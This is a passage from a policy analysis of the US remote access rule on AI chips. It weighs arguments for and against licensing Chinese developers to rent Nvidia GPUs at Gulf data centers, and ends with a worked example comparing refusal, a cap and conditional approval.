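State ownership makes outside supervision harder. A local regulator that ordered G42 or Humain to drop a large tenant would be acting against a company controlled by the state or one of its senior officials. The owner may also hold shares in the tenant or want good relations with Beijing. But the Emirati and Saudi governments both have large projects that depend on continued American supplies, and they could lose much more than one lease if an embarrassing case came to light.

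A reviewer should ask who inside the operator can refuse a customer, and whether that person's pay depends on sales. The operator should disclose any investment that it, its owner or a sister company has in the customer. If there is such an investment, someone outside that ownership group should repeat the screening before the operator gives the customer access to the servers.

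## Deciding whether a Chinese customer should get a license

BIS reviews applications under the remote access rule case by case, so an official has to weigh the arguments for and against each license. The rule's purpose favors refusal. But in announcing it, BIS also committed the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". A Shanghai retailer that rents Nvidia chips in Riyadh to build a shopping assistant fits that description fairly well.

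### How far computing limits Chinese developers

People who would refuse a license argue that the only thing Chinese developers lack is enough advanced chips, so every cluster they rent eases the main constraint on them. In their view, these companies already have the engineers, data and money to compete with American ones, and they learn quickly from published research.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The most specific recent evidence that chip access limits Chinese developers comes from a Reuters report on Moonshot. People familiar with the company estimated that its major releases would take at least twice as long without overseas computing. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the Reuters report and adds that Moonshot rents the computing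 it trains on and prefers providers abroad. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

Moonshot's release dates fit that estimate. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule it would release its next flagship, K4, in January 2027. K4 could now slip to around mid-2027.

Moonshot had also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to Faisal, citing The Information. Renting a B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, more than ten times what the rule allows without a license. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could be set back by up to nine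 months.

An official should discount this evidence somewhat. The sources are anonymous, and people close to a company may blame US rules for delays that have other causes. American companies have also made it harder to train a model on the answers of a more capable one, a practice called distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* discusses the limits on distillation and on chips together, and outsiders can't easily separate their effects. Developers can also partly make up for missing chips with better model designs. Z.AI built its GLM-5.4, released in November, on a model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it perform like models three or four times as large.

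Moonshot's estimate also assumes that it loses all its overseas computing, but an official decides on a single lease. Refusing a lease for 1,000 chips in Abu Dhabi delays a developer only if it can't rent them somewhere else, and Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe. Section 744.24 also applies in Europe, so refusing a Gulf lease achieves much more if BIS refuses similar leases elsewhere.

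### A lease compared with a purchase

A Chinese firm can train as good a model on rented chips as on chips it owns, and renting means it doesn't have to smuggle servers or pay for a data center. Opponents of rental therefore see no reason to let Chinese firms rent chips that the United States bars them from buying.

Supporters reply that the US government can end a Chinese company's lease on chips abroad, whereas it can't take back chips already in China. The remote access rule supports their argument. BIS gave operators 90 days to get a license for their existing large Chinese tenants, and if BIS refuses, those tenants should lose access to the chips in February 2027.

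Ending a lease stops further training but does not recover the models the tenant has already trained. Developers save copies of a model throughout a training run, and a tenant can download the latest one every day. If BIS revoked a one-year license after six months, the developer would keep the results of half the planned computing. BIS can therefore use the threat of revocation to influence a tenant that needs the chips next year, but revocation is a poor remedy if BIS objects to a model that has already been trained.

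Renting also costs more than buying. A B300 at $7.19 an hour costs about $63,000 a year, while the rack prices in Megaspeed's records work out to a purchase price of roughly $48,000 per chip. The rent includes electricity, cooling and repairs, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but a developer that rents for three years pays far more than the hardware is worth. The expense limits a start-up like Moonshot more than it limits Alibaba.

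### Military use

Opponents of rental are right that no check on the tenant can rule out military use. A general-purpose model can serve military users as well as commercial ones, and the developer may not know or control who uses it later. The problem is worse when the developer publishes the model's weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models, because a military laboratory can then download the model and run it on Chinese chips without dealing with the Gulf operator.

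This argument covers every application to train a general-purpose model, so an official who accepted it in full would have nothing left to decide case by case. BIS has not treated the risk that way in its policy on H200 sales to China, which requires exporters to certify that the chips are not for military use and that military users will not get remote access.

An official can instead look for facts that make military use more likely with this applicant than with others, such as a defense contract, a state laboratory among the shareholders, or a request for work on satellite images. The argument is much weaker for a tenant that only runs a finished commercial model, because the lease produces no new weights to pass on.

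### Who earns the money

The economic case for approval starts from the revenue that American companies lose when they cannot sell. Jensen Huang, who Stan reports resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, had argued that this revenue could fund American jobs and innovation. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* describes the administration as gambling that revenue and innovation from the Gulf will outweigh the added risk of technology reaching adversaries, but leaves open whether the gamble is a good one.

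That argument is about selling chips to Gulf companies, and it is weaker for renting those chips to Chinese ones, because the rent goes to the operator. Nvidia gets its money when it sells the servers, whoever uses them afterward. A Chinese tenant adds to American revenue only if the operator would otherwise have bought fewer chips, or if the operator is American.

Early evidence suggests that operators can find other tenants. According to a headline in The Business Times, Asian data centers are sounding out American customers to replace Chinese demand. The index price of a B300 fell only 7 percent between the end of October and late November, but most existing Chinese tenants could stay until February, so the price may fall further once they leave.

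CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* reports that Senate Democrats attacked the 2025 Gulf deals for depriving American developers of chips they needed. If they are right about the shortage, the revenue from a Chinese tenant in Riyadh hardly matters to the United States, because Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else.

### Whether refusal helps Huawei

Supporters of rental warn that refusing a license will make Huawei a stronger competitor. A developer that rents Nvidia chips writes its software for them and has little reason to work through the problems with Huawei's. If it loses access to Nvidia chips, it has to get its software running well on Huawei's, and the improvements it pays for also benefit every other Huawei customer.

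Moonshot's behavior gives this argument some support. According to Faisal, the company plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, which it might not have done if it had enough Nvidia capacity abroad. But it has also looked harder for computing in Europe. If Chinese capacity can't meet the demand, many developers will train less for a while. Huawei gains little from more orders if it already sells every advanced chip it can make. The effect on Huawei's software could still be considerable over several years, but nobody has measured it.

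Access to rented chips did not stop the shift to domestic ones, either. Chinese companies were already running finished models on domestic chips while they trained abroad. An official should therefore treat the help to Huawei as a real drawback of refusing licenses in general, but a very small one in any single case.

People often make a similar argument about the Gulf states themselves. CFR's *Trump's AI Gamble* notes that critics of the AI Diffusion Rule, including model developers and cloud companies, said its limits would push countries toward Chinese AI infrastructure. According to KSL, the Trump administration has said much the same about blanket restrictions. This argument supports selling chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but it does not show that Humain would turn to Huawei because it had to refuse one Chinese tenant. Humain has also promised not to build on Chinese technology.

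### What China may import under the H200 policy

On January 15, 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of the H200 and similar chips to China and Macau, and began to review them case by case. Companies in China can now seek to obtain these chips themselves, which looks more generous than a lease. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory, matters most for running finished models. The GB300s that the United States authorized for G42 and Humain exceed both limits.

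| | Limit in the H200 policy | H200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | 15,832 | 60,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Below 6,500 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Dense 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | None | 989 | 2,500 |

A GB300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H200, but it is about two and a half times as fast in the 16-bit arithmetic that many developers use for training.

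BIS attached conditions that an exporter has to certify:

- American customers have enough supply, and the exports will neither delay their orders nor take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- China and Macau receive at most half as much computing power in a given product as customers in the United States have received. If American customers had bought 1 million H200s, exporters could send up to 500,000.
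- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer describes its physical security and how it screens customers, and keeps military and blacklisted users from reaching the chips remotely.
- The exporter lists the intended remote users that are in China or have a Chinese parent, and those from seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
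- If the buyer rents the chips out, neither it nor its customers may pass weights trained on them to users that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

This policy helps an applicant who wants to rent H100s or H200s in the Gulf. If a Beijing developer may apply to own 1,000 H200s in Beijing, an official will struggle to explain why renting the same chips in Abu Dhabi for three months is too dangerous, especially since an American officer can visit Abu Dhabi much more easily. BIS describes the remote access rule as aligning protections for remote computing with those for physical shipments. For these chips, that reasoning supports reviewing rental applications with at least as open a mind as applications for shipments.

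In the same document, however, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. A Shenzhen company can apply to import H200s and get a case-by-case review, but its Dubai subsidiary would probably be refused the same chips. BIS did not explain the difference. The reason may be that the cap and the laboratory tests work only if BIS can count the chips that leave the United States for China, and purchases by subsidiaries elsewhere would be much harder to track. Leasing in the Gulf has a similar weakness, because a chip that a Chinese company uses in Abu Dhabi does not count toward the cap.

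The consistency argument also fails for GB300s because the case-by-case policy would not let a Chinese company import them. Approving a GB300 lease would give the tenant a better chip than it could import under that policy, though only for a limited time.

The policy's practical effect is easy to overstate. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* predicted that licenses would follow, but noted reports that some Republicans in Congress wanted new limits, and questioned whether Beijing would let its companies buy the chips. Reports that Moonshot still lacks capacity at home suggest imports had not ended the shortage by November.

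BIS could use the conditions as a model for Gulf leases, but a developer that publishes its weights could not meet the last one without special permission, because it cannot name the recipients in advance. BIS would have to decide whether a license for Moonshot, for example, forbids the company from openly releasing any model it trains.

### What Gulf operators and governments have at stake

Gulf operators need tenants for a great deal of planned capacity, and Marks's argument that Chinese companies are the natural ones still makes commercial sense. If data centers in Malaysia and Singapore lose their Chinese customers under the remote access rule and look for American ones, operators in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh will also face more competition for the customers Washington prefers.

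They also have a serious objection to the rule. An Emirati company that owns the building, paid for the servers and follows Emirati law may still need US government permission to serve a customer from Shenzhen. An American cloud company could apparently serve that customer from Texas without this license. BIS also applied the requirement to chips that operators had already bought, including some that had arrived with no conditions on customers.

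The American answer is that buyers always knew these chips were under US jurisdiction and remain free to buy others. That is reasonable for future orders, but less convincing for an operator that signed a lawful lease in 2025 and may now owe its tenant damages.

No Gulf operator or government appears to have made this objection publicly by early December 2026. They depend on Washington for their next delivery of chips, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, even suggests that turmoil at Nvidia and uncertain US policy could give the region's technology companies an advantage.

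Gulf officials also complained after the United States began requiring licenses for their chips in 2023. Major projects stopped or fell behind schedule, which greatly frustrated policymakers who preferred American technology, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. Chinese companies took the opportunity to offer AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Two years later, President Trump loosened limits on some chip sales to China itself in return for a share of the revenue. AGSI, the institute where Marks is a fellow, observed that people in the Gulf saw this as a sign that chip policy had become more accommodating and transactional. Operators who share that view may expect to negotiate over a Chinese tenant rather than accept a refusal.

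The UAE's ties with China also give an American official reason for caution. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate there, and KSL's story cites a source who said that organized smugglers had sent AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Smuggling diverts the chips themselves, so it doesn't prove anything about renting them. But an official who relies on an operator to watch its tenants will want to know whether the operator has ever lost track of its servers.

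### The dispute over the UAE rule

Since July 2026, the UAE rule has let G42 and other approved recipients get advanced chips without a license. The debate over the rule also concerns how much an official can rely on Emirati oversight. In Just Security, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy object that the administration relaxed the controls significantly and that it is unclear what the United States received in return.

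Similar doubts arose over the first Gulf deals in 2025. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes worries in Washington about placing so much computing power in states with ambivalent ties to the United States. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that some officials and legislators complained that the UAE agreement lacked precise safeguards to keep the chips in vetted environments. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, by contrast, describes the projects as possible prototypes for later partnerships, though it warns that without effective governance and continuing US leverage they could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

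According to Baker McKenzie, BIS justifies the rule by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its role during Operation Epic Fury (the 2026 US campaign against Iran), its commitment to effective export controls and its close commercial ties with the United States. Only India already had that status when the UAE received it in September 2024, Morgan Lewis notes. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) argues that the old classification sent a mixed signal because it treated a close security partner as a serious diversion risk. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens access to license exceptions but does not abolish license requirements, and that BIS still has to approve recipients by name. This corrects coverage that described the rule as making controlled goods license-free for the UAE.

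Squire Patton Boggs is right about the form of the rule, and an unknown company in Dubai gains little from it. But for approved companies, the rule has nearly the same effect as abolishing the license requirement. G42 no longer has to apply for each delivery, and the published rule does not limit how many chips it may receive.

The critics' question about what Washington got in return also has no full answer. The defense partnership dates from 2024 and the large investment promises from 2025, so neither was new in July 2026. Help during the war was new. Some commitments on export controls may have been new too, but their terms aren't public. Washington does have leverage over G42 and Core42, because their status expires in April 2027.

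BIS no longer reviews each delivery to an approved recipient. When such a recipient submits a section 744.24 application, the official should therefore demand at least as much information about the customer as a shipment license would have required, regardless of how good relations with Abu Dhabi are.

### China's threat of countermeasures

On November 17, the day after BIS released the remote access rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

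Beijing's vague threat to retaliate against the whole rule is of little use in deciding a single license. Beijing is unlikely to retaliate because BIS refused one lease in Riyadh, and if it wants to retaliate against the rule, approving that lease probably won't stop it. The threat matters more to the White House, which could offer easier licensing in exchange for something else in negotiations with China. The outcome of a pending application may therefore depend more on those talks than on the operator's safeguards.

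Beijing's interests are mixed, too. If JD Supra's doubts about H200 purchases were well founded, Beijing may prefer Chinese companies to use domestic chips even when American ones are available. In that case, a US refusal would help Beijing move companies to domestic chips, but it would hurt developers such as Moonshot.

### One application, three decisions

Suppose an Abu Dhabi operator with no other Chinese customers applies to lease ten racks, or 720 GB300s, to a Beijing developer for a year. The developer wants to train a new general-purpose language model and has no known military ties. The racks total 43.2 million TPP, 3.6 times the threshold. The exemption for recommender systems doesn't apply because, according to EconoTimes, it covers access for that purpose alone.

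BIS could refuse the license, approve the whole lease with conditions, or approve a smaller lease of, say, four racks. Even after a refusal, the developer could rent two racks without a license. The table assumes the chips sustain 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed and rent for $7.19 an hour.

| Decision | Racks available | Operations in a year | Compared with training DeepSeek-V3 | Annual rent |
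|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2, without a license | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 times | $9 million |
| Cap | 4 | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 times | $18 million |
| Approval with conditions | 10 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 times | $45 million |

Refusing the license denies the developer four-fifths of the computing it asked for. It costs the operator up to $36 million in rent, or much less if an American tenant takes the other eight racks. It also leaves BIS with fewer ways to watch the developer, which might rent two racks from each of several operators without any of them knowing about the others.

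If BIS approves a license, it could require named users, monitoring equipment on the racks, an independent audit and renewal every three months. These conditions would make resale and direct military access less likely, but they would not slow the developer, which could comply with all of them and still train a model with seven times the computing used for DeepSeek-V3. If the rule is meant to slow such developers, conditional approval would largely defeat its purpose.

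A cap is easier to enforce than a promise about how the chips will be used, since an auditor only has to count racks. But BIS would have to limit how long the developer uses the racks as well as how many it uses, because ten racks can do as much work in under five months as four racks can in a year. The cap should also cover any capacity the developer rents from other operators, which the developer would have to declare.

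Refusing this applicant is most consistent with the rule. The developer is the kind of customer BIS meant to restrict, the chips are better than those it could import under the H200 policy, and refusing one lease would lose little revenue and give Huawei little help. An official who thinks the rule is a mistake would decide differently, but that question is for policymakers to settle.

Other facts would change the answer. If the developer wanted four racks to adapt an existing model for hospitals, and an engineer confirmed that the work needed that many, a capped license would be reasonable. If Alibaba Cloud wanted the ten racks to run finished models for Emirati banks, approval with conditions would fit better, provided that the operator controlled which programs could run. If the first developer asked for about 1,800 H200s, which match the 16-bit computing power of ten GB300 racks, BIS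 would have to explain why it would consider allowing those chips to be exported to Beijing but not allowing the developer to use them in Abu Dhabi.
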